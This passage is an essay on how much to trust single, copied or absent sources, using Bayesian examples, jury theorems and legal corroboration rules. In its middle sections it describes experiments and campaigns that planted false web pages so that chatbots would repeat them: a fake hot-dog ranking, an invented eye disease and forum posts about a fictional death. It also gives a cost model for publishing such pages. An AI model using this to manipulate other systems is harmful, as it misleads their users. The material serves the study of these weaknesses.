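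Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, varied the claim and the source separately. Some participants read that Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough. Others read that he recommended valium, or that Michael was a drug addict. Across six such topics, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 before and after learning what the source had claimed. Unexpected claims lowered the source's rated reliability by 1.12 points on average, while expected claims raised it by 0.45. So participants used the claim to judge the source, even though nobody had told them whether the claim was true.

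Reliable sources raised belief in a claim by 1.84 points, but unreliable sources lowered it by 0.72. The drop doesn't fit Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an unreliable source is at worst uninformative, so its report can never make a claim less likely. Collins and colleagues compare this model with one by Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be *anti-reliable*, tending to report the opposite of the truth. A used-car dealer who praises one car over another might be such a source. Motive may also matter in the cough example, since a drug addict who recommends valium may want some.

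In simulations based on Olsson and Angere's model, groups typically split into opposed camps, which can happen when each side treats the other as anti-reliable, taking its statements as evidence for the contrary. Treating the source as anti-reliable makes little difference in the two running examples. If the website tended to report the opposite of the truth, its story would be evidence that the politician was alive, but the reader was already 99.99% sure of that. If the museum were anti-reliable, its claim would rule out only 14 March 1848, leaving 14,609 other days.

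### Why two credences of 90% can differ

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%. One report with a likelihood ratio of 81 would raise it to 90%, and so would four independent reports with a ratio of 3 each, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If the reader then discovers that a source makes its stories up, the probability falls back to 10% if that source was the only one, but only to 75% if it was one of the four.

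In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. He pointed out that more evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later introduced a related idea, *resilience*, which is how little a probability would change if various further facts came to light.

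A longer track record is also stronger evidence of a museum's reliability. Suppose one museum got nine of ten checked dates right, and another got 900 of 1,000 right. Going by these records, a model should be about 90% confident in each museum's next date. If that date turns out to be wrong, the first museum's record drops to 82%, while the second's stays at about 90%.

Resting on a single source makes a claim more vulnerable to news about that source, but not to other evidence. If a new, independent source denied the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9, the credence would fall from 90% to 50% in both of the cases above, whether the claim had one report behind it or four. News about a single source is therefore worth looking for. Ten minutes spent finding out who runs a website could lower the credence in a claim that rests on it alone from 90% to 10%, but would lower it much less if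 the claim had three other independent sources.

The figure "90%" doesn't show this difference. A person or model that records only the number can't identify what to revise when a source turns out to be unreliable. For example, if the museum withdraws its page after a model has learned the date in training, the model can't identify which of its beliefs should change.

### Pages written for models to read

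In their debate, Reid's and Hume's followers mostly treat speakers' honesty as independent of how hearers respond. This is a reasonable simplification for conversation, partly because speakers know that people disapprove of those who give them false information. But someone who publishes a page for chatbots to find may never meet anyone it misled, and the page may be worth making only if chatbots believe it.

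Suppose 1,000 pages are each the only source for a claim about accounting software, and 900 of the claims are correct. A model that repeated them all would be right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a page costs £20 to produce and earns its publisher £1,000 if chatbots repeat it. Publishing a false page is then profitable if the chance that chatbots will repeat it is above 2%. If companies respond by adding 2,000 false pages, the share of correct claims falls to 30%. If models stop believing claims that rest on a single page, publishing false ones is no longer profitable, and over time such claims become worth believing again. Tax offices have a similar problem, because the number of people who cheat depends on how many returns the office checks.

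A model cannot measure the reliability of pages that are the only source for a claim once and then rely on that figure, because its own policy on trusting such pages helps to determine how reliable they are. A figure from before chatbots used web search may be too high now. The effect should be strongest where someone gains from being believed, as with product recommendations, and weakest for facts like an obscure painter's date of birth. Even for those facts, trusting a page by default is not completely safe, because some people plant false pages as a joke, a protest or a test.

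In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a false article on his personal website as a test. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened, and put him first. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked. During the interview, the host searched for another list Germain had made up, of traffic police who are good with hula hoops, and Google's AI summary described two of the officers and their tricks.

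A careful reader would have noticed that Germain had put himself first in his own hot-dog ranking. Like Laplace's witness who had bet on number 79, an unreliable author would favour one particular answer. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, this means a high value of *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim. Suppose that the prior probability that Germain is the champion is 10%, and that the page has an even chance of being reliable. If an unreliable author would name himself nine times in ten, the page raises the probability that he is the champion only to 19%. If the page had named a stranger with the same prior, whom an unreliable author would pick one time in 100, the probability would rise to 92%. Germain similarly notes that traditional search engines sent people to his page, where they could see that he might be biased. He also cites a study in which about 44%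 of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions drew on a company's own blog post ranking itself first. That figure measures the use of self-interested pages, some of which may be accurate.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page that put her at the top instead, but the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. Germain thinks his claim probably won because it now appeared on more pages, including a BBC article that repeated it only to explain that it was false. So her failure doesn't show that the chatbot had become more sceptical.

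Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. She mentioned it in blogs and in preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed, so the several reports of the condition all came from her. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among the chatbots that presented the condition as real. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that when she described the symptoms, chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other possibilities.

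The default rule allows trust only when there is no special reason to object, so it would not have excused this mistake. Osmanovic Thunström's paper gave many reasons. It stated that the entire paper was made up, gave its lead author a name meaning "the Lying Loser", and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Some humans missed these signs too. A peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited the paper and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which made the claim look better supported. The mistake was a failure of the monitoring that Fricker asks for and Goldberg and Henderson accept.

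In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo made an error close to the example of the politician's death. Its AI-generated results said that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames forum members who had been posting about Vance's death from rabies to mislead AI systems, and the AI for combining material from several sources badly. The system accepted a claim whose prior probability was so low that the posts should mainly have reduced trust in the people who wrote them. Because the campaign involved many posts, the case doesn't show what a single page could have done.

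Chatbots have done better in broader tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment run with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly challenged the false claims, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, but still challenged the claims more often than not.

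Results also varied between chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones 53% of the time. A chatbot can fail to debunk a claim without believing it, and the gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. But some answers did rely on fake sites. When NewsGuard asked about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Microsoft's Copilot cited a false story from a site in a network of 13 fake news sites.

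The good results in NPR's test may not carry over to claims that appear on only one page. Governments spread their stories widely, so journalists and fact-checkers have often written about them, and a chatbot can find the rebuttals. Nobody had written a rebuttal of Germain's hot-dog contest when the chatbots first repeated it. A published rebuttal doesn't always help, though. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about that material.

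## Independent agreement, copying and shared origins

Suppose a second web page, run by a local history society, also gives the painter's birth date as 14 March 1848. If the society copied the museum's page, the match adds no evidence for the date. If both looked up the date in the parish register, the match is good evidence that the museum didn't misread the entry, but not that the priest wrote down the right day.

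### What independence means

The usual test is conditional independence: for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one report doesn't help to predict the other. With A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two reports, this means:

P(E₂|E₁, A) = P(E₂|A)

P(E₂|E₁, not A) = P(E₂|not A)

Independent reports can still be related. Two good sources should usually agree, because the truth influences both. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, compare reports to symptoms of flu. People with a sore throat are more likely to have a fever, because flu can cause both. But among people who definitely have flu, those with a sore throat may be no more likely than the rest to have a fever.

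Different authors, outlets or wording don't guarantee conditional independence. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis. The doctors may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training that leads to similar mistakes. Two differently worded diagnoses could still be dependent in all three ways. Identical wording doesn't prove copying either, since two people who consulted separate records of the same event would both write "14 March 1848".

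### Two pages with the same birthday

Suppose everyone agrees on the painter's year of birth, which leaves 365 possible dates (ignoring 29 February). Each of two pages gives the right date half the time, and otherwise is equally likely to give any of the 364 wrong dates. After seeing one page, a reader should be 50% confident in its date, as in Laplace's lottery.

An independent second page will give the same date with probability 0.5 if that date is right, but only 0.5/364, or about 0.0014, if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 364, so the match raises the reader's credence from 50% to 99.7%.

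Now suppose that the second author copies the first page half the time and otherwise does independent research. If the first page is right, the second will match it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the first page is wrong, the second will match it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0014 = 0.5007. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.5, so the credence rises to 60%.

| Chance that the second author copies | Credence after both pages give the same date |
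|---|---|
| 0% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

A small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreement because two independent pages would rarely give the same wrong date. A second report multiplies the odds of A by P(E₂|E₁, A) / P(E₂|E₁, not A). The numerator can't exceed 1, so the more likely the second source was to repeat the first one's mistake, the less its report can raise the odds.

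The same limit applies to the example of the politician's death, where the reader's credence was 90% after the first website's report. Suppose a second website is just as careful when it does its own reporting, but republishes one in five of the first site's stories without checking them. Its report can multiply the odds by at most 5, which would raise the credence to about 98%. A fully independent report from an equally careful site would have raised it above 99.999%.

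A reader can check for copying by comparing the two pages on other dates that are already known. A shared correct date is only weak evidence of copying, because an independent page would be correct half the time. A shared wrong date multiplies the odds of copying versus independent research by 728, because an independent page would make that particular mistake only once in 728 tries.

Independent sources can agree on a wrong answer if they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose two databases each give the right date half the time, and each enters 1 January in a quarter of cases when the right date is some other day. If both say 1 January, a model should give that date only about a 1% chance of being right, even though neither database copied the other.

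### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement between unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable, provided they tell it independently. False witnesses could tell many different stories, he reasoned, so they would rarely tell the same one. In the birthday example, if each page gave the right date only 5% of the time, one page would justify a credence of 5%, two that agreed would justify 50%, and three would justify 95%.

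Lewis thought that each report must have at least a little initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985 while defending *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, without needing a foundation of already justified beliefs. He claimed that if the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no report had any credibility on its own.

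Michael Huemer published a proof against BonJour's claim in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general one in 2002. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets it out for two witnesses, the following conditions can't all hold:

1. The reports are conditionally independent.
2. Neither report has any credibility alone: P(A|E₁) = P(A) and P(A|E₂) = P(A).
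3. Together they support the claim: P(A|E₁, E₂) > P(A).

The proof assumes that all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under the second condition, each report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Under the first condition, the ratio for both reports together is the product of their separate ratios, which is also 1. So if two pages each pick a birthday at random and happen to agree, the credence in that date stays at 1 in 365.

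This may seem hard to believe, because if twenty pages that supposedly picked dates at random all chose 14 March, most people would suspect that their authors knew something. But that suspicion gives each report some credibility. If the reader gives each page an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being reliable, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, agreement among all twenty raises the reader's credence in that date from 0.3% to 58%.

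Part of the dispute is about what "no credibility" means. William Roche reads BonJour as saying only that a single report leaves the claim as likely to be false as true. Each page in the birthday example fits that description, because it leaves the credence at 50%. But it has raised the credence from 1 in 365, so it has plenty of credibility in Lewis's sense. On this reading, the proof doesn't refute BonJour, but Lewis could accept BonJour's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a non-standard account of what it means to lack credibility.

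Huemer later decided that his proof didn't refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper of the same name, he argues that a coherentist can reject the first condition. It is enough that, once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. The same comparison determined how much a second page added to the first.

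Two reports can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose a dealer who knows whether a claim is true gives two people one card each. The dealer picks cards of the same colour if the claim is true and of different colours if it is false, choosing at random which colours to use. One red card is no evidence either way, but two red cards prove the claim. The reports are not conditionally independent, because anyone who knew whether the claim was true could work out the second colour from the first.

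But two black cards would also prove the claim. Huemer found that this problem is general. Under his weaker condition, if neither report has any credibility alone but the two together support the claim, then the absence of both reports must support it too. A coherentist wouldn't want to count two witnesses' failure to say that John robbed the bank as evidence that he did.

Huemer's solution is to redefine what it means for a report to have no credibility alone. On the new definition, if one witness asserts the claim and the other doesn't, the probability of the claim stays where it was. This avoids the problem but creates a serious difficulty for BonJour. Two independent witnesses who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time would satisfy all the new conditions, because their reports cancel out when they disagree. Yet either report would be useful to a listener who hadn't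 heard the other. Huemer's conditions are therefore consistent, but they no longer require each report to be worthless alone. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, defends BonJour without using probability. He uses Paul Thagard's ECHO model, which scores sets of beliefs by how well their members explain one another. If there is only one report and nothing is known about the witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" get the same score. When independent witnesses agree, truthfulness scores higher. This fits BonJour's intuition, but the scores aren't probabilities, so they don't give a reader a credence.

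Lewis's position is the useful one for a reader deciding how much to trust several weak pages. Agreement among them can greatly strengthen the evidence, but only if each page has some connection to the truth and isn't too likely to repeat the others' mistakes.

### Many readers of the same evidence

When several people examine the same evidence for themselves, their agreement falls between copying and full independence. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, a weather forecast is right 80% of the time about whether there will be a storm, and the listener starts with a credence of 50% in a storm. Two friends each pass on the forecast correctly 80% of the time. Hearing one of them predict a storm raises the listener's credence to 68%.

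If a second friend merely repeats what the first said, the credence does not change. If the second friend heard the same forecast separately, the credence rises to 76%, because the first friend is now less likely to have misheard. If the second friend heard a different, independent forecast, it rises to 82%. However many friends heard the same forecast, their reports cannot raise the credence above 80%, because the forecast itself is only 80% reliable.

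Dietrich and List found a similar limit for juries. Under Condorcet's classical *jury theorem*, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and their votes are conditionally independent given the truth. With 101 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Real jurors usually hear the same evidence, which may be misleading. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If the first ten jurors wrongly vote to convict, the eleventh probably will too, because the same hair misleads them all. Dietrich and List therefore assume that votes are independent given the evidence, rather than given the truth. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority's probability of being right approaches that of an ideal judge of the evidence.

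Suppose an ideal judge of the evidence would be right 90% of the time, whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, and each juror has a 60% chance of agreeing with that judge. An observer starts with a 50% credence in the defendant's guilt. If ten jurors vote unanimously to convict, the classical calculation raises this credence to 98%, but Dietrich and List's raises it only to 89%. On their calculation, adding jurors could never raise it above 90%, so if conviction requires 95%, no unanimous jury would be enough, however large.

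In *Jury theorems*, a later survey, Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann conclude that the idea that large groups are infallible is wrong in almost all real applications. A hundred editors who have read only the first website's announcement of the politician's death are in the same position as the jurors. If they all believe it, their agreement shows that the announcement is convincing, but a well-made hoax would be convincing too. An editor who phones the politician's office could add new evidence.

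### How many independent reports are they worth?

For numerical estimates, a formula gives the value of partly dependent reports. Suppose k historians each estimate the year in which the painter finished a picture. Their errors are equally large on average, and any two have the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The k estimates are then worth this many independent ones:

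k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between historians. If v is the variance of one estimate (its average squared error, if the estimates aren't biased), the variance of the average is v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, compared with v/m for m independent estimates. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the formula. As k grows, m approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

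| Error correlation (ρ) | Worth of 2 reports | Worth of 10 reports | Worth of 100 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the correlation between historians is 0.5, a hundred of them provide less evidence than two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, ten historians provide almost as much evidence as the same number of independent ones, but a hundred provide only half as much.

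In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) shows that the formula is exact for estimates with normally distributed errors, but warns that it isn't generally right for other kinds of evidence. In the example of the two birthday pages, when the second author copies half the time, the correlation between one page being right and the other being right is 0.5, so the formula counts them as 1.33 reports. Using that number would give a credence of 88%, but the correct figure is 60%.

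### When a dependent report is worth more

Dependence doesn't always make a report less informative. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In one version, Bailey reads Campbell's report before finishing her own, and her assumed error rate falls to 10% if Campbell is right but rises to 40% if Campbell is wrong.

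| What the reader has seen | Credence in sabotage if Bailey worked alone | Credence if Bailey read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 50% | 60% |
| Both report sabotage | 94% | 90% |

Bailey's access to Campbell's report helps when the reader has only Bailey's, because it makes her more accurate overall. It also helps when the experts disagree, because Bailey knew about Campbell's contrary finding and still reported sabotage. It is better for her to have worked alone only when they agree. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove mathematically in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that dependent reports can provide more support than independent ones when some are missing or the reports contradict one another.

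The advantage depends on how Bailey uses what she reads. In the 2018 paper, 200 people also estimated how often she would be wrong after reading Campbell's report. Their median answers were 15% if Campbell was right and 36% if Campbell was wrong. On these figures, Bailey's report alone would justify a credence of 81%, barely more than if she had worked alone. On their mean answers, about 21% and 38%, it would justify only 76%, so reading Campbell's report would have made hers less useful.

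A museum curator who has consulted another expert may deserve more trust on a single-source claim than one who hasn't. But a reader who then finds the other expert's page shouldn't count its agreement as fully independent.

People seem to understand the value of independence better than they apply it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), told participants that a fire investigator had blamed arson for a warehouse fire. When asked which of two other investigators they would rather hear from, most participants chose the one who hadn't seen the original report. But each investigator's conclusion changed their belief in arson by about the same amount. The design may have contributed to this, because participants read both new reports and had to imagine, while judging the second, that they hadn't seen the first.

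The calculations become harder when someone else has already combined the reports. Suppose the two friends who predicted a storm tell a third, Danny, and the listener hears only from him. His prediction should be worth more if he noticed whether they had heard the same forecast and allowed for it. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the standard Bayesian method can't show how much more unless the user specifies how Danny responds to each combination of reports. A reader of a news story that cites "two sources" has the same problem, because the story's value as evidence depends on whether the reporter asked where each source got the information.

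### Many AI reports from one document

Some AI systems give the same document to several agents, which may be copies of one model, and combine their answers. Bara studies the risk that such a system treats the number of answers as the amount of evidence. The paper's title refers to *Sybil attacks*, in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many.

Bara's first result is that processing a piece of evidence can't add information to it. If Θ is the unknown fact, E the original evidence and Y any collection of reports produced from E alone, then:

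I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

Here I stands for *mutual information*, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A second summary of a document can still be useful, because it may include something the first left out. But all the summaries together can't contain more information about the fact than the document does.

The words "from E alone" matter for language models because a model summarising the museum's page might correct the date using something it learned in training. Its summary would then contain information that wasn't on the page, and the model's weights would count as further evidence.

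Bara's second result concerns a system whose credence is based only on the reports. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 50%, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time both say it is true. If the second copied the first, the right credence is 0.70. If they are independent, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845. The reports are identical in both cases, so the system must assign the same credence. That credence will be off by at least 0.072 in one of the cases, even if the system is given the sources' exact reliability.

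With more possible answers, the unavoidable error can be much larger. For the two birthday pages, the right credence is 0.5 if the second page is a copy and 0.997 if it is independent, so any single credence must be off by at least about 0.25 in one of the two cases.

A system that can't tell copied reports from independent ones can still be well calibrated. If half of all pairs of 70% reliable sources are copies, then claims that both sources report as true are true about 75% of the time, and the system could correctly give them all a credence of 75%. But it would be overconfident about the copies and underconfident about the independent pairs. To do better, it would need information about where the reports came from.

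Bara tested these ideas with a small language model that read invented memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave enough figures to work out a company's quarterly revenue, but the figures contained an error, so even a perfect reading would give a slightly wrong answer. The model also made its own mistakes. Bara then used several formulas to combine the model's estimates into a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

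One formula treated every estimate as independent. Its ranges contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the formula made the ranges much narrower although the estimates had hardly become more accurate. This overconfidence came from the formula, since the model only estimated revenues. The experiment didn't test how confident the model would be if it saw all 32 estimates itself.

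Using separate memos removed the problem. The same formula's ranges contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time when all 16 estimates came from one memo, and 92.7% of the time when they came from 16 memos with independent errors. With the 16 memos, a formula that accounted for which memo each estimate came from had the same 92.7% rate.

When there was only one memo, allowing for the shared source wasn't quite enough. The ranges contained the true revenue as little as 85.0% of the time, because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo (the correlation between these mistakes was about 0.72). When Bara also corrected for this, the ranges contained the true revenue between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. On Bara's figures, any number of readings of one memo by this model would be worth only about 1.2 independent reports, compared with about 3 if its reading mistakes had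 been unrelated. Bara added the correction after seeing the simpler formula fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

A further experiment tested whether software could detect shared origins by comparing the wording of the explanations attached to the estimates. The software grouped similar explanations and counted each group as one source. Changing the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while using four memos instead of one changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero.

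This result shows that similar wording can be a misleading sign of a shared origin, but not how often it misleads in practice. Bara had replaced the model's own explanations with stock text unrelated to the particular memo, so the software had almost no chance of detecting the true origins. Real copies often keep distinctive phrases or mistakes that reveal the copying.

A record of where each report came from would be more useful than the report's wording, but Bara notes that such a record wouldn't settle everything. Two reports with separate recorded origins might still share an unrecorded source. And if a system gives more weight to independent reports, people who want to influence it have a reason to hide that theirs share an origin.

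## What a missing second source shows, and rules that require one

The website's report of the politician's death left the reader with a credence of 90%. Suppose that a day later no other outlet has the story. If the politician died, the chance of such silence is perhaps 1 in 1,000, since reporters everywhere would have tried to confirm the news. If the report was false, the chance is perhaps 70%, since some other site would have repeated the mistake in the other 30% of cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.001/0.7, or 1 to 700. The odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of the death to about 78 to 1 against, and the credence falls to about 1%.

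The lack of a second source is evidence against a claim, and its strength depends on how many other reports the claim would have produced by now if it were true. Ten minutes after the website's announcement, most newsrooms would still be making phone calls, so their silence would be weak evidence. The table gives assumed figures for the rest of the day.

| Time since the report | Chance of silence if the death is real | Chance of silence if the report is false | Credence in the death |
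|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 0.2 | 0.85 | 68% |
| 6 hours | 0.02 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 1 day | 0.001 | 0.7 | 1% |

On these figures, a reader who plans to look for a second outlet after a day has a 93% chance of finding one, which would raise the credence to 97%, and a 7% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 1%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 90%, the reader's starting credence. Anyone who would count a second outlet's report as evidence for the claim therefore has to count the absence of one as evidence against it, at least slightly.

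Finding no second source for the painter's date of birth should have almost no effect on a reader's credence. Few people write about obscure painters, so even a correct date might appear on only one page. The painter was also born on some day even if the museum has the wrong date, so other pages are about as likely to give a birth date either way. By contrast, if the politician is alive, other outlets have no death to report. Suppose the chance of finding no other page with a birth date is 97% if the museum is right and 98% if it is wrong. The reader's credence then falls from 95% to about 94.95%. A date missing from specialist sources could matter more. If three dictionaries of artists give the year 1848 but no day, their editors may have looked for a record of the day and failed to find one, and a reader should wonder where the museum got its date.

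### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg is known for his work on this kind of reasoning, including a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). For example, someone in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States can dismiss the idea, because the newspapers would have reported it. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, which uses this example, sets out five conditions that Goldberg thinks make such an inference reliable enough for knowledge:

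1. Some source exists that tends to report on matters of this kind.
2. That source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. The person has not come across any such report.
5. The person would have come across the report if the source had published it.

Goldberg has a different test for whether the belief is justified. The person must be sensitive to the social conditions that make the five conditions likely to hold, such as how reliably and quickly the press reports wars. If newspapers happened to be unable to report on wars for that one hour, the person in Manhattan wouldn't know that Canada was at peace. The belief could still be justified, because newspapers usually report wars promptly and the person's expectations reflect that.

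A language model that answers from its weights can't have seen news from after its training ended. If a user says that a politician died today, the model's lack of memory of the death is no evidence that the politician is alive.

People also overestimate what their news sources cover. Goldberg (2022), in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over the past two decades, saying he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but had received little news coverage. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the more troubling example of a white factory worker in 1980s Detroit who hears that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason, and rejects the story because his newspaper hasn't reported it. A lack of news reports is strong evidence that the Eiffel Tower is still standing,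 but weak evidence about conditions in the local prison, especially now that many towns have lost their newspapers.

Absence of evidence can therefore be evidence of absence, contrary to the saying. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, argue that where a source covers a subject well enough, a lack of good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it. They also mention a real report much like the one about the politician. In December 2012 the website of the German magazine Der Spiegel published an obituary of the former president George H. W. Bush, who was alive. A reader who found nothing about his death in the American press a day later would have had excellent grounds for disbelieving the obituary.

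### Records that may have been lost

Historians have a harder problem, because a record may have existed and disappeared. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes three questions that Timothy McGrew proposes for such cases. If the event happened, how likely is the author to have noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is the author to have recorded it? And how likely is the record to have survived and be known to historians?

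Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that historians would have a record of the event if it happened. If each is 90%, that chance is 73%, so they would have no record 27% of the time. Assuming there would certainly be no record if the event didn't happen, someone who started out 50% confident that it did should drop to 21% on finding no record. If each probability is 67%, their confidence should drop only to 41%.

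Milstead applies this to an argument by Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, that the second-century bishop Papias didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels's evidence was that Eusebius, a later church historian, doesn't mention Papias referring to them. This argument needs six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If all six are 95%, a 50% credence that Papias knew these Gospels falls to 21%, but only to 49% if all six are 60%.

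Writing about the argument from silence in 1966, John Lange doubted that historians could find such probabilities, since an event may be the only one of its kind. Milstead replies that a reasonable range is enough. This seems right for extreme cases. Nobody needs an exact figure to see that a day's silence about a famous politician's death is strong evidence against the claim that he died, or that an argument with six uncertain steps is weak.

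### When every outlet is silent for the same reason

If ten outlets each had an independent 50% chance of missing a death for a day, all ten would miss it about one time in 1,000. But the outlets may all be silent for the same reason. For example, a politician's family might persuade the press to hold the news until relatives have heard. If such embargoes delay news of just 2% of deaths by a day, the credence that the politician has died is 21% after a day's silence, instead of 1%. Censorship can have the same effect. North Korea announced Kim Jong Il's death two days after it happened, and in the meantime the lack of reports was hardly any evidence that he was alive.

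A search can miss reports that other outlets have published. An English-language search may miss a death that is front-page news in Budapest. A search engine may not have indexed the latest stories, or a model's search tool may fail and return an empty page. If there is a 5% chance that the search would have found nothing whether or not the story was true, the reader's credence falls from 90% to only 39%. If nobody has searched, it should stay at 90%. The same applies to a model that hasn't searched, even if it writes that no other outlet has confirmed the story.

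### Two witnesses

Many institutions never treat a single report as enough, rather than working out how much it is worth. Deuteronomy forbids putting anyone to death on the word of a single witness. The emperor Constantine told Roman judges not to accept a lone witness, however high his rank. Medieval European courts influenced by Roman and church law came to require either a confession or at least two witnesses, according to *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023), a ruling by the High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's highest criminal court.

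These rules govern what a court may do, whatever the judge believes. A jury could be sure that a lone witness was telling the truth and still have to acquit. David Hume, a Scottish lawyer and nephew of the philosopher, explained around 1800 that, under the law, it was better to let guilty people escape than to risk convicting someone on one person's word, even if the witness had an excellent character.

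The rule guards against a single liar or honest mistake. The Scottish judges note that the ancient version counted witnesses rather than sources of evidence. In court, counting witnesses comes close to counting independent sources, because a separate ban on hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what others told them. For example, two bystanders who both saw a stabbing are two independent sources.

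The requirement was meant to prevent wrongful convictions, but it also gave courts a reason to extract false confessions. Continental lawyers treated one good witness as half a proof, and in serious cases judges could use this as grounds for torturing the accused until they confessed.

The US Constitution has a similar rule for treason, a charge that governments can easily turn against their opponents. A conviction requires "two Witnesses to the same overt Act" or a "Confession in open Court", so a prosecutor can't combine a witness to one meeting with a witness to another. In 1945 the Supreme Court overturned Anthony Cramer's treason conviction. Enough FBI agents had watched him drinking with German saboteurs to meet the two-witness requirement, but what they saw didn't show that he had helped the enemy.

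### How Scotland loosened its rule

In criminal cases, Scots law still requires corroborated evidence both that the crime happened and that the accused committed it. The corroboration doesn't have to come from a second eyewitness. In Hume's example, one person sees a stabbing, and others see the accused running away or notice blood on his clothes. If the eyewitness had made the story up, the blood probably wouldn't be there.

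A harder question is whether an alleged victim's statement shortly after the crime can corroborate that person's testimony in court. John Burnett, another Scottish legal writer, argued in 1811 that a witness's earlier account to someone else leaves the fact "resting on his single testimony". The courts took the same view from 1938. In the 2023 ruling, seven judges decided that a victim's visible distress soon after a rape, and words spoken in that state, can both corroborate the victim's account.

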